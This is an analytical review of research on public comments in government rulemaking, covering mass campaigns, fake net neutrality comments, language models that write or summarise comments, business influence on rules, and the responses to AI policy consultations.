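Judge-Lord searched for runs of ten words that appeared in 100 or more comments, treated the matching comments as a campaign and traced them to the organisations behind them. In a hand-checked sample, coalitions that pursued a public cause ran a campaign in 183 of 317 cases. Coalitions that mainly pursued private interests, usually those of businesses, did so in 61 of 158. The public interest campaigns were also larger, averaging about 205,000 comments against 50,000. (Judge-Lord puts the public interest share of campaigns at 67%, but these counts make it 75%. The lower figure is the public interest share of all the coalitions in the sample, including those that ran no campaign.)

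Judge-Lord argues that businesses already do well when few people are watching, so they have little reason to run mass campaigns unless an opponent has run one first. The counts support only a weaker version of this claim, because 26 business-led coalitions ran campaigns that no public interest campaign opposed.

A few groups organise most of the comments. Ten organisations generated 44% of them, and nine of the ten are closely allied environmental groups. Of the 100 largest organisers, 87 belong to public interest coalitions, and only one of those, a gun rights group, is on the political right. Commenters therefore mostly supported proposals while Obama was president and opposed them under Trump. Officials can infer from a huge count that a group with a long mailing list has taken up the issue, but a low count may only mean that no such group has.

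Some campaigns manufacture support, a practice known as astroturfing. The American oil industry's main association funded groups that collected signatures at fairs and bars, apparently in exchange for shirts, hats and water. Axcess Financial, a payday lender, had its shop staff ask customers to write against a 2016 proposal to restrict payday loans. One customer who did so complained that "some of the fees are a bit high", one of the problems the proposal was meant to address.

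Judge-Lord found few astroturf campaigns in data from Regulations.gov. These data leave out the best-known case of fabricated comments, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, collects comments through its own website.

### The net neutrality comments

In May 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its Obama-era net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. The FCC's Republican majority voted for the repeal on 14 December, and the final text, *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2018), appeared in the Federal Register the following February.

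By then the New York Attorney General was investigating the use of New Yorkers' names on comments they had not written. In May 2021, the investigators reported that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. The figures below come from an Associated Press article, *New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021).

| Who sent them | Comments | Position on the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | More than 8.5 million | For |
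| A 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | Against |
| A group the investigators could not identify, often using foreign addresses | More than 1.6 million | Against |
| Everyone else | About 4 million | Mixed |

More of the fake comments opposed the repeal than supported it, but the industry's side spent far more money. Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. It hired six lead generators, firms that collect consumers' details for marketers, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The firms were supposed to sign people up, but instead they used names and addresses they already held and claimed that these people had agreed. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes one firm that copied the details of about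 1.4 million people from a data breach.

Internal documents show that the organisers wanted to give Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", and therefore found no breach of New York law. They did criticise the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role. In 2021, three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, and Insurance Journal (2023) reports that another three later agreed to pay $615,000.

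The FCC had refused to delay its vote, and Pai explained why in letters to senators in January 2018 (FCC, 2018). He wrote that the agency did not decide by tallying comments, had never verified commenters' identities and gave nobody's comment extra weight because of who they were. He also wrote that it had not relied on comments that merely declared support or opposition. When people complained that someone had commented in their name, the FCC invited them to file a statement saying so. *FCC says fake comments won't delay its net neutrality repeal* (Decker) quotes the final order, in which the agency gave the same reason for rejecting a delay.

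In *Statement of Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel, Dissenting*, the Democratic commissioner objected to the agency's refusal to give journalists records about the comments, and asked what it was hiding. According to Fortune (2018), Pai replied that comments from a fake email service had supported Rosenworcel's position.

By Pai's reasoning, the fake comments could not have changed the decision because the FCC did not rely on them. But the same reasoning applied to the roughly four million other comments unless they argued a point of law or policy, so a form comment sent in good faith had no more effect on the FCC than one sent under an invented name.

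### Why agencies discount numbers

The FCC's position is close to the standard one, since American law treats comments as information, not votes. The number of comments also depends heavily on who organised them, and the 2017 docket showed that it is easy to fake, which is a practical reason to discount it.

Agencies also have limited staff. Caputo (2026) argues in the law article *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that when agencies receive more comments than they can handle, they prioritize sophisticated parties whose objections suggest they may sue. On this account, officials set form letters aside partly because the senders will not sue.

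Judge-Lord offers a reason to be less dismissive. Coalitions that run mass campaigns nearly always file a detailed technical comment too, so an official who ignores the form letters still receives the argument. What the official loses is information about how many people the coalition can bring with it, which no opinion poll is likely to measure for an obscure rule. (Whether this support changes the final rule is a separate question.)

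### Campaigns in Europe

The European Commission does publish percentages, so it has to decide which responses to include in them. Under its manual, staff should look for replies that match on every closed question or are almost the same on the open ones, and should treat ten or more identical replies as the sign of a campaign. The Commission then analyses campaign replies separately, as it did with 1,594 of them on the Digital Fairness Act.

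Setting aside campaign replies can exclude nearly everyone who responded. A 2020 European Commission consultation on companies' duties towards workers and the environment drew 472,066 replies, and all but 855 came through campaigns, according to Russetti's *Campaigns and Consultations*, a post for the European Institute of Public Administration, which trains officials. The Commission reported very little of what the campaign replies contained, and one organiser complained to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman decided that the Commission had followed its own guidelines, but not the spirit of the EU treaty.

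The consultation on the EU's digital COVID certificate drew about 385,000 replies, of which the Commission identified only 218 as part of campaigns. Almost all the others opposed the certificate, and a quick search of Twitter found several accounts sharing the consultation link, often with hostile remarks. Russetti takes this as a sign of coordination, although many angry people might have found the same link without coordinating.

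Russetti screened 12 campaigns and sorted them by how much they asked of supporters. Crustacean Compassion, an animal welfare group, explained the issue to its readers and suggested how they might answer one open question. Other groups, such as Anti-Slavery International, supplied a completed questionnaire to copy. Petitions were the least demanding, and more than 40,000 people signed one on burning wood for energy. Officials get only a name from each signer, so they can't tell which parts of the text that person agreed with.

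Twelve campaigns are too few to show how common each type is, and Russetti could include only those that had left a trace online. But they expose a weakness in the Commission's test, which detects copying but not organisation. Campaigns that ask people to use their own words leave few duplicates, so the Commission will probably count their supporters as independent respondents. It groups supporters separately when a campaign gives them a completed form.

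### Does low-quality input swamp the record?

The best recent evidence on the quality of comments is *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 42.3 million comments to 44 American agencies between 2016 and 2026. The FCC received 30.6 million of them. The researchers grouped near-identical texts and used a language model to analyse representative comments from each group. The model classed about 30% of all comments, and nearly 10% of those from individuals, as specialist, for example because they cited statutes or addressed specific provisions.

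Commenters also focused mostly on a few provisions of a proposal, and the rest drew one or two points each. A slogan such as "hands off our Medicare" would instead match many provisions at once. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the record does not fit the common belief that low-quality comments swamp the process.

Specialists' share of the comments depends on whether identical letters are grouped. Suppose a proposal draws 100,000 copies of one letter and 60 other comments, 20 of them from specialists. Specialists sent 0.02% of the comments, but if the copies are counted as one text, they wrote 20 of 61 texts, or 33%. The second figure is a better guide to what an official can learn from the docket, provided the agency can find the duplicates.

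Grouping also shows how arguments differ between types of commenter. Industry wrote most often about costs and jobs (63%), law firms about legal authority (67%) and unions about safety (39%). Individuals covered more subjects, most often the environment (35%) and health (20%). An agency that looked mainly for cost and legal arguments would miss much of what unions and individuals said.

### When a language model writes the comment

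Language models make duplicate comments much harder to find. A campaign could use one to write 100,000 letters that make the same point in different words, and neither the Commission's ten-copy test nor a search for shared phrases would reliably catch them. The Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, found that form letters had already become more sophisticated between the FCC's 2014 and 2017 net neutrality dockets, before chatbots were widely used.

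There is little evidence of how many comments AI now writes. Caputo states that AI-generated comments are already flooding rulemakings, but cites a commentary on whether ChatGPT will break notice and comment, published in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release.

The volume of comments would matter even if agencies kept giving no weight to how many people took each side. An agency needs to read a form letter only once, even if it receives a million copies, but a thousand different technical comments might each contain a significant objection that it has to answer. A company that wanted to slow a rule down could use AI to write long, plausible objections in bulk. The FCC's practice of ignoring who sent a comment would not protect it against this.

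AI could also help people who have something to say but cannot write like lawyers. Caputo proposes an official tool that would explain a proposal in plain language, ask how it affects the user and turn the answers into points the agency must address. This would make proposals easier to understand, whereas form letters let people comment without having to understand them.

Spangher and colleagues gave five AI models 558 real proposals, asked how each proposal should change, and compared the answers with 43,371 claims from human commenters. Between 18% and 30% of the models' claims matched one that a person had made. The models were much better at matching people's style and ways of arguing, so their answers sounded like public comments but mostly made different points.

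For example, 5% of GPT-5 mini's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of human claims. About 60% of its claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of human claims, and fewer than 1% drew on personal experience, compared with 6%.

The researchers also checked whose views the models' points supported. When a model and a person made a point about the same thing, the researchers recorded whether the two points agreed.

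| Model | Agreed most with | Agreed least with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Industry (68%) | Unions (61%) |
| GPT-5 mini | Government bodies (65%) | Unions (48%) |
| GPT-4o mini | Government bodies (68%) | Unions (38%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Government bodies (47%) | Unions (26%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Government bodies (68%) | Expert organisations (40%) |

Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models mostly reproduced the claims of government and industry and rarely those of unions, advocacy groups or individuals. They suggest that a proposed rule's formal language leads models to write like lawyers and officials. Unions' claims also tended to be uncommon among other human commenters, though less so than in the models' comments. The gap was smallest for GPT-5, a 2025 model run at a low reasoning setting, so current models may do better.

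Telling a model to write as a union member changed its stance much more than its arguments. Giving models facts from other people's comments helped more, raising GPT-5's match rate from 18% to 25%. This suggests that the models lacked information these groups have, and that someone who asks a chatbot for a comment should first tell it what has happened at their workplace or on their street. Otherwise the chatbot will probably write a competent comment about procedure.

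### When software reads the comments

At least seven American federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Canada's government used AI on the replies to its 2025 call on AI strategy, while the British government promised that people would read the replies to its copyright consultation.

Systems for analysing consultation comments usually follow similar steps. Software first compares the wording of the comments and groups near-duplicates. A language model then classifies each comment by the writer's position, main argument and type, such as company or citizen. Officials receive a list of themes with counts and examples, and can organise their response around it.

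Caputo suggests that agencies group comments by the issues they raise and answer each group. This would be appealing for a rule like the EPA's recent standard for fine soot particles, which drew 700,000 comments and, Caputo notes, took the agency three years to change one number. Agencies could count form letters as a sign of public interest but not as independent evidence, and would have to publish the weights they used.

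The choice of model can change the list of themes found in public comments. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) ran four models on 1,260 comments about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. The models were 93% to 96% accurate at telling support from opposition, measured against 150 comments the researchers had labelled themselves. But when asked to name each comment's main argument, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 produced more than 230 themes on average, Llama 3.3 produced 162 and Mistral Medium 137.

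Different models' lists had few themes in common. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of themes that two lists shared by the number of different themes in both lists together, so identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Lists from two different models scored 0.03 on average, which means that two lists of 200 themes each would share only about 12. Lists from the same model scored 0.13 when the researchers reworded its instructions, so changing the model affected the themes more than rewording the instructions did.

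These scores exaggerate the disagreement because they compare the labels as text, so "food access" and "access to food" would count as two themes. But the models also differed in how evenly they spread comments across themes, which does not depend on wording. An agency that tested only how well its software identified support and opposition would have passed all four models, and its officials might then have read quite different accounts of the public's concerns depending on which model the agency chose.

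Giving the models a fixed list of 17 categories, which experts had drawn up for the same docket, removed most of the deep disagreement. Najera and colleagues argue that this hid the disagreement rather than resolving it, because a comment that makes two arguments still gets only one category. In a smaller test, a person and the models each labelled 40 comments, then revised their labels after seeing the others'. The person's revisions often introduced an interpretation that no model had offered. This is a reason to keep people involved, but the test had only one annotator and one docket, so it doesn't measure how much software misses.

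There is less evidence on whether software treats some commenters worse than others. Spangher and colleagues worry that a summary which always settles on the procedural reading would give an agency "what the median lawyer would have said". However, their experiment tested models that had to invent comments, whereas a model that summarises is given the union's own words. The bias may be smaller when models summarise, or it may reappear in which arguments they treat as the main ones. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model a docket in which they already know each group's arguments and checking which ones appear in the summary.

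AI triage should be compared with human triage, which already favours people who write like lawyers. A model can at least read every comment, including the handwritten note that a hurried official might skip. But officials differ in what they overlook, while a single model could overlook the same kinds of comments in every docket that an agency runs through it. Najera and colleagues recommend running several models, keeping their labels separate and having staff review the comments on which the models disagree. This would cost more than running one model, but far less than reading 700,000 comments by hand.

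## Do the groups that respond most also change the policy?

Businesses submit most of the comments on a typical American rule, but the agency can reject all of their arguments. To show that respondents changed a policy, a researcher would need to know what they asked for, what the policy became, and what it would have been without them. The last of these can't be observed, so every study of influence relies on some substitute for it.

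### How researchers measure influence

Researchers usually compare the proposed rule with the final rule and treat the differences as possible results of the comments. A court ruling, a new president or the agency's own second thoughts could also explain a change, and the comparison misses influence that keeps a rule unchanged.

Researchers can measure influence more closely by recording what each commenter asked for. For *Policy Influence*, a chapter of the dissertation *Public Pressure Campaigns and Bureaucratic Policymaking* (2021), Judge-Lord had research assistants list each organisation's main demands and score the result from −2, if the rule moved decidedly against those demands, to 2, if the organisation got most of what it wanted.

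In 2008, for example, the EPA proposed to stop letting states and companies measure larger soot particles as a stand-in for the finest ones. Of the 163 comments, 129 opposed the change, and most of these were short notes supporting a 63-page submission from a group of trade associations. The EPA went ahead but let states wait until they next revised their air quality plans. Judge-Lord gave the opponents a score of −1, a coalition of three environmental groups that supported the change a 1, and six state regulators who had asked only for the delay a 2.

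The side with nearly 80% of the comments lost, so the number of comments did not decide this rule. The example also shows a weakness in the scale, which gives the highest score to people who ask for little. The EPA might have allowed the delay even without the lobbying. Judge-Lord therefore calls this measure "lobbying success" and, in the dissertation's *List of Key Terms*, reserves "influence" for cases where the lobbying caused the outcome.

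A third method is to match wording. Dwidar and Thomas (2024), for instance, used plagiarism-detection software to compare comments with final rules. Software can handle thousands of documents, and a long passage that appears in both is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the method misses cases where a commenter persuades an agency to delete a paragraph or change one number.

Similar wording can also hide a large change in meaning. Replacing "must" with "may", for example, can remove a duty. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used software to compare proposed and final versions of the same legal requirements and sort the changes into minor and substantive edits. They then read the pairs without seeing the software's answers and judged whether a company would have to do anything differently. Among 116 requirements that had attracted several commenters, the software found 58 minor edits,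 while Fan and Yao found 15.

### Business influence on ordinary rules

The best-known evidence that business changes policy is *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), in which Yackee and Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on lower-profile rules from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters had an important influence on the content of final rules, and other commenters did not. Business influence grew as the business share of comments grew.

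That second result suggests that participation bias in the comments also skews the policy change, but it doesn't prove this. Companies may comment more on rules where they have the best arguments, or where they know officials are open to persuasion, and either could explain both the comments and the result.

Other research suggests that business does best when few others are involved. Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, studied 40 rules and found that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 agency rules reviewed by the White House Office of Management and Budget. Lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the rule. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only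 public interest groups did.

The business advantage is less clear on more contentious rules. In Judge-Lord's sample, which consists mostly of rules that drew unusually many comments, business-led coalitions were no more successful than others. Larger coalitions tended to do better, whoever led them. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar likewise reported in an interview with the Niskanen Center that agencies respond most to coalitions that represent diverse organisations. The studies cover different agencies and years as well as different kinds of rule, so publicity may not explain why their results differ.

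### The EPA, one requirement at a time

A long rule can contain hundreds of separate requirements, such as deadlines, pollution limits and reporting duties, and a commenter may care about only two of them. Fan and Yao therefore examined individual requirements instead of whole rules. They chose 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, favouring those that had drawn a lot of attention, and used a language model to extract the requirements and match them to 70,075 comments. They checked samples of the model's work by hand and mostly agreed with it.

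The model found comments on only 684 of the 12,243 proposed requirements in the rulemakings, or 5.6%. The EPA revised 69% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 52% of the rest. Part of this gap reflects differences between rulemakings, since some rules attract more comments and also change more. Within the same rulemaking, the link between the number of commenters and revision was weaker and could be due to chance.

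The EPA revised roughly 6,300 requirements. Even if these included all 684 requirements that drew comments, nearly nine in ten revisions would have been to requirements that no matched comment mentioned. Fan and Yao take this as evidence that comments don't drive most changes, but their figures probably understate the role of comments. More than half of the EPA comments in their full collection consisted only of an attached file, while attachments made up just 2% of the comments they analysed. Judge-Lord notes that sophisticated lobbying organisations almost always send their comments as attachments, so the study may have missed many of the submissions most likely to matter.

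The direction of the comments made little difference. The EPA revised 62% of the requirements that had at least one opponent and 68% of those that had at least one supporter. An agency that simply followed majority opinion should have revised the opposed ones more often. (The two groups overlap, since one requirement can have both opponents and supporters, and a supporter may also want changes.)

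Fan and Yao also looked at whether organisations sent most of the comments on a requirement. Among the heavily discussed requirements that the EPA altered, the agency changed the substance of 57 of the 70 where they did and 43 of the 45 where they did not. The rate was slightly lower where organisations were the majority, but the comparison is uncertain because "organisations" include environmental groups as well as companies, and Fan and Yao had to guess who was an organisation from the title of each comment. Under a stricter way of guessing, organisations were the majority on only four requirements, too few to compare.

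Fan and Yao conclude that inequality arises mainly before the agency responds, because some groups are much better able to find the requirement that affects them, understand it and contest it in time. This fits other research on the burden of commenting. But their evidence that the EPA treats commenters alike within a single rulemaking is weak. They acknowledge that their estimates are too imprecise to rule out either no difference or quite a large one.

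### Do campaigns change the result?

Public interest groups often try to make up for their disadvantage with mass comment campaigns. Judge-Lord tested whether this works by comparing coalitions that ran campaigns with coalitions that didn't. The sample consisted of 31 rules that attracted a campaign and 45 on which the same organisations commented without one.

There was little sign that campaigns helped. Public interest coalitions that ran one scored about a point lower on the five-point scale than similar coalitions that did not. Business-led and other private coalitions scored about half a point higher with a campaign, but the estimate is too uncertain to rely on. One coalition of 15 environmental groups organised about 944,000 comments in favour of a rule on which waters federal law protects, and it scored 1. The three environmental groups in the soot case also scored 1, without a campaign.

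Lost campaigns are not evidence that campaigning backfires. Judge-Lord suggests that businesses campaign mainly when they think they can win, while public interest groups also campaign to recruit members and donors, even when they will probably lose. Many of the losing campaigns came during the first Trump administration, when the groups that run most campaigns were opposing rules that officials were determined to pass. Supporting the proposal was by far the strongest predictor of success, worth 1.5 points, partly because agencies often publish a rule unchanged.

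Campaigns may work indirectly, through Congress. In the early 2000s the Federal Trade Commission proposed a "Do Not Call" rule to restrict telemarketing, and consumer groups encouraged thousands of people to support it. Officials later told Judge-Lord that the response "scared off" members of Congress whom the industry had counted on to stop the rule. The year after the campaign, Congress passed a law confirming the agency's power to enforce it.

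There is little statistical evidence that comment campaigns gain influence through Congress. Rules that attract more mass comments also tend to attract more letters from members of Congress, but a controversial subject would produce both. In the chapter's summary, Judge-Lord states that coalitions do better when more legislators support them, and that legislators side disproportionately with business-led coalitions. The chapter's regressions don't support either claim. Each additional member of Congress on a coalition's side was associated with a gain of 0.008 points, effectively nothing, and other things being equal, public interest coalitions had slightly more congressional support than private ones. In the dissertation's *Conclusion*, Judge-Lord still considers Congress the most likely route for campaigns to have influence, but the Do Not Call case is better evidence for that than the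 regressions are.

### Do comments matter at all?

Several researchers have found that comments rarely change anything important. Marissa Golden studied 11 rules and found only one where the revisions changed the core of the policy. William West interviewed officials who had worked on 42 randomly chosen rules and concluded that agencies avoid fundamental changes because they have already spent years on the proposal and might have to consult again. According to Fan and Yao, Alexander Love (2026) examined 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies made no corresponding change to the text in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.

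A skewed set of comments may do little harm if no one's comments have much effect on policy, but even small changes can be valuable to the people who asked for them. Most studies would count a six-month extension to a compliance deadline as minor, yet it could save a company millions.

*Deliberative Rulemaking*, the study of 125 rules by Wagner and colleagues, is more favourable. It concluded that all three agencies it examined took commenters seriously and went well beyond the legal minimum. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards, held hearings at which companies and unions could question each other's witnesses. The FCC invited people to reply to each other's comments. The EPA talked mainly to the companies whose chemicals it wanted tested.

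Law students recorded whether each agency accepted or rejected the comments it discussed in the final rule, and whether the resulting changes made the rule stricter.

| Agency and type of rule | Rules | Business share of comments | Who else took part | Changes made after comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, chemical testing | 38 | 89% | Public interest groups were absent from 31 rules | 91% weakened the rule |
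| OSHA, workplace hazards | 39 | About two thirds | Labour groups commented on 87% of rules | 51% stricter, 42% less strict |
| FCC, broadcasting | 48 | About two thirds | Individuals sent about a fifth of comments, and companies often opposed each other | Twice as many towards less regulation as towards more |

(The FCC's shares leave out two rules that drew thousands of individual comments. The EPA figure covers only changes whose direction the students could identify, about half of them.)

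Business submitted about the same share of comments to OSHA and the FCC, but after the comments OSHA's rules tended to become stricter and the FCC's looser. The share of comments from business is therefore a poor guide by itself to which way a rule will move. The presence of an organised opponent may matter more. Unions were outnumbered at OSHA but nearly always took part, and the agency sometimes accepted compromises between them and employers. The agencies also differ in their legal duties and their politics, so this comparison can't test that explanation.

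Another limitation is that the study relies on each agency's own account of the significant comments. An agency that wanted to appear open-minded could describe its changes as responses to comments, and one that had ignored an awkward point could leave it out.

### What happened before the proposal

Nearly all the comments on the EPA's chemical testing rules came from industry, usually with nobody arguing against them, yet the EPA rejected more than twice as many as it accepted. Someone who read only the comments and the final rule might think the agency was standing up to the companies.

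But before it published a proposal, the EPA had usually been in touch with outside parties, mostly companies and trade associations, about 28 times. In the three rules that Wagner and colleagues studied in depth, the agency either relied on industry to draft the proposal or negotiated the text with industry before publishing it. In one of the three, it made the rule stricter than the draft it had worked out with industry. Companies may have lost at the comment stage because they had already won most of what they wanted, or because the agency's scientists found their remaining objections unconvincing. The researchers could not rule out either explanation.

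Comparing proposed and final rules can miss influence that came before the proposal. Suppose an agency plans to limit a pollutant to 10 tonnes a year and the industry wants 60. After several meetings, the agency proposes 40. The industry asks for 60 again in its comments, and the final limit is 45. A researcher who compares the two published texts finds that industry got 5 of the 20 extra tonnes it asked for, or a quarter. Measured from the agency's original plan, it got 35 of 50, or 70%. Industry can have this early influence even without meetings, because an agency that expects objections or a lawsuit may write a higher limit into its first draft.

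The public record of OSHA's rule on formaldehyde, a chemical that can cause cancer, is misleading. In its explanation of the final rule, the agency accepted far more of the points from academics and non-profit groups than it rejected, and industry had much less success. But before that, a lawyer for the industry's trade association had met a senior OSHA official every month, while unions had asked for meetings several times and got no reply. None of these contacts appears in the agency's public file.

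The record can also exaggerate the influence of weak groups, because they comment selectively. Suppose business comments on 100 rules and gets its way on 50. A small charity can comment on only ten of them, so it picks those where officials already seem sympathetic and gets its way on eight. Its success rate is 80%, against 50% for business. But it got its way on only eight of the 100 rules, and officials might have agreed with it anyway.

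Not all weak groups behave like this. A group that campaigns on hopeless causes to attract members will look less influential than it is. And people who like a proposal often don't comment at all, so nobody records their success when it goes through unchanged. In Fan and Yao's sample of comments, explicit opposition was more than twice as common as explicit support. To correct for this, a researcher would have to know why each group commented or stayed silent, and public files rarely contain that information.

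### What a skewed response can reveal

A skewed set of respondents is a reason to look more closely at a policy, especially when no well-informed opponent has responded. Officials still hear the main objections to each side's claims if two thirds of the comments come from companies that disagree with each other or face a well-informed union. But if all the comments come from one industry, on a technical rule that no newspaper has covered, nobody outside the agency may be checking that industry's claims. This was the situation with the EPA's chemical testing rules, and almost every change whose direction the students could identify weakened the rules.

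Even then, the changes might be improvements. A company that shows a test is unreliable can influence the rule without harming anyone. To decide whether the outcome is biased, someone who knows the subject has to judge the change on its merits, rather than just count respondents.

A balanced set of comments is weak evidence of balanced influence, because the important bargaining may have happened earlier and in private. The most useful evidence would be the drafts officials wrote before meeting anyone and a complete list of the meetings that followed. Agencies seldom publish these drafts, and their meeting lists are often incomplete.

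## Who answered governments' calls for comment on AI?

In January 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a request for information on 6 February and accepted replies until 15 March. The call was open for 37 days, although a White House statement later called it a "seven-week span". The office put the replies online in April. NITRD, the federal coordination office that helped to run the call, lists 10,068 of them, excluding duplicates and submissions that did not address the request. At least four groups have since analysed the replies.

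### Ten thousand replies, mostly about copyright

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, used AI to sort the replies and extract their policy proposals. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), individuals sent 9,313 replies, or 93%. About 40% of these were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, more than 90% were very short, and about 95% concerned AI and copyright. IFP identified 721 replies from organisations as the most likely to contain policy ideas. With individuals counted as one group, the stakeholder diversity index is about 1.2.

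Some letters on this subject came from templates. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of American calls for comment on AI, prints two that are almost identical. In both, an "everyday American" accuses OpenAI and Google of seeking special treatment under copyright law, but one writer is an artist in the animation industry and the other owns a small business. The 95% may therefore partly measure how many people a campaign reached. But individuals had already raised the same worry in reply to an earlier American call, on AI accountability. The AI company Imbue analysed their replies and found them overwhelmingly negative, and more concerned with jobs and copyright than with discrimination or uncontrollable systems.

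Analysts disagree about how much of the Action Plan record is useful. IFP classed more than 90% of the individual replies (over 8,300) as non-substantive. In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) discarded only 485 replies as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that read "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" They kept hundreds of replies that made no detailed proposal but condemned AI as theft or called for a halt to its development.

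The share of the record that counts as noise rises from 5% to more than 80% if a reply has to contain a policy proposal rather than just an opinion on policy. IFP's test, which requires a proposal, suits someone collecting ideas for a plan, but an official who wants to know what people object to would discard most of the relevant replies by using it.

### What firms and civil society asked for

Carvão and colleagues closely read 45 replies to compare the positions of technology companies with those of civil society: 31 from technology firms, investors and industry associations, 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks, and three from other companies. They also used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort every reply by type of sender and by up to two of six "worldviews", such as accelerationist, safety advocate or national security hawk. In a trial, Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo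 agreed on the type of sender about 99% of the time and on the worldview about 85% of the time.

The researchers defined civil society so broadly that their sorting is of little use for studying it. Their category includes individuals, charities and universities, but also trade associations and companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. It contains 9,318 of the 9,583 replies they kept, or 97%. Any average for this group mostly reflects individuals writing about copyright, and the group combines the United States Chamber of Commerce with civil rights groups.

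The close reading found that technology companies generally wanted light regulation, federal rules that override state ones, and investment in energy and computing. They disagreed about much else. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, while Microsoft and IBM argued that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. Meta opposed export controls on openly released models, but Anthropic wanted restrictions on some models and argued that the government should require safety tests if there was evidence of critical national security risks. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation.

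Civil rights and digital rights groups asked for bias audits with legal force, ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress, and room for states to write their own rules. Companies rarely mentioned discrimination. The researchers chose the 45 replies themselves, so this could reflect their selection, but IFP found a similar pattern using a different method, a count of topics. Developers of the most advanced models concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

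### What the plan took up

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the replies using topic modelling, a statistical technique that groups words that tend to appear together into topics. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's impact on life, while other groups wrote mostly about its development. The plan mainly covered the same topics as the private sector's replies, such as security, policy and development, and gave less prominence to individuals' concerns.

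The administration had set the plan's aims before it asked for comments. Trump's order came two weeks before the request for information, and according to NITRD, the plan was meant to sustain American "dominance" in AI and spare companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". A plan with those aims would have resembled the private sector's letters even if nobody had read them, so the resemblance doesn't show that companies influenced it.

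Companies also had good reason to use the administration's language. A firm seeking permission to build data centres will naturally present them as a matter of American leadership. Tech Brew (2025) counted 22 uses of the word "freedom" in OpenAI's 15-page reply.

Like keyword counts, topic models don't measure which side a writer takes. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that state legislatures had begun to address fairness. Both letters would count toward a topic about state regulation. Under the plan, federal agencies were to consider limiting funds to states whose AI rules might get in the way, which is much closer to Google's position.

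The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, compared the plan with 755 replies from organisations. IFP counted 721, presumably because the two classified some senders differently. The plan includes several common requests, such as investment in AI skills, energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and companies. It omits three others: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. It also makes opposition to "woke AI" a priority, although only a few organisations had raised it. On this evidence, the administration's own views explain the plan better than any one group's letters.

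Comparing topics can still show whose subjects the plan left out. Individuals were by far the largest group of commenters, and nearly all of the 9,000 or so raised copyright, which the plan doesn't address. Officials had not simply overlooked the subject, since Trump spoke about it when he announced the plan. He disagreed with the individuals, arguing that enforcement should not hold back innovation.

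A specific proposal would be better evidence of influence if it appeared in a comment and then in the plan, but not in the order or in anything officials had said before. IFP's searchable database of 4,784 recommendations from the replies would be a good place to start looking for one.

### Three calls in three countries

The Action Plan was unusually prominent. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines three smaller calls. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked in 2024 about AI models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Australia's industry department asked in 2023 how to support responsible AI. Colombia's science ministry asked in 2024 for comments on a draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI. The figures below come from the paper's tables, which differ slightly from its text.

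| Type of respondent | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 (74%) | 161 (36%) | 1 (1%) |
| Firms | 30 (9%) | 106 (24%) | 18 (25%) |
| Business and trade associations | 9 (3%) | 30 (7%) | Not listed separately |
| Universities, research bodies and think tanks | 25 (8%) | 66 (15%) | 42 (58%) |
| Non-profit and civil society groups | 17 (5%) | 65 (15%) | 3 (4%) |
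| Public bodies | 0 | 5 (1%) | 8 (11%) |
| Other | 4 (1%) | 14 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 326 | 447 | 73 |

Business did not send a majority of the replies to any of the three calls. If firms and trade associations count as one group, the stakeholder diversity index is 1.8 for the American call, 3.8 for the Australian and 2.5 for the Colombian.

The Colombian column is hard to compare with the others. The ministry asked people about their work, so a professor who replied in a personal capacity would probably count as academia. In the American call, people who described themselves only as "artist" or "systems engineer" counted as individuals. More ordinary citizens may have responded in Colombia than the table suggests, though evidently not a wide range of them, since 80% of respondents said they had expertise in education, research and innovation.

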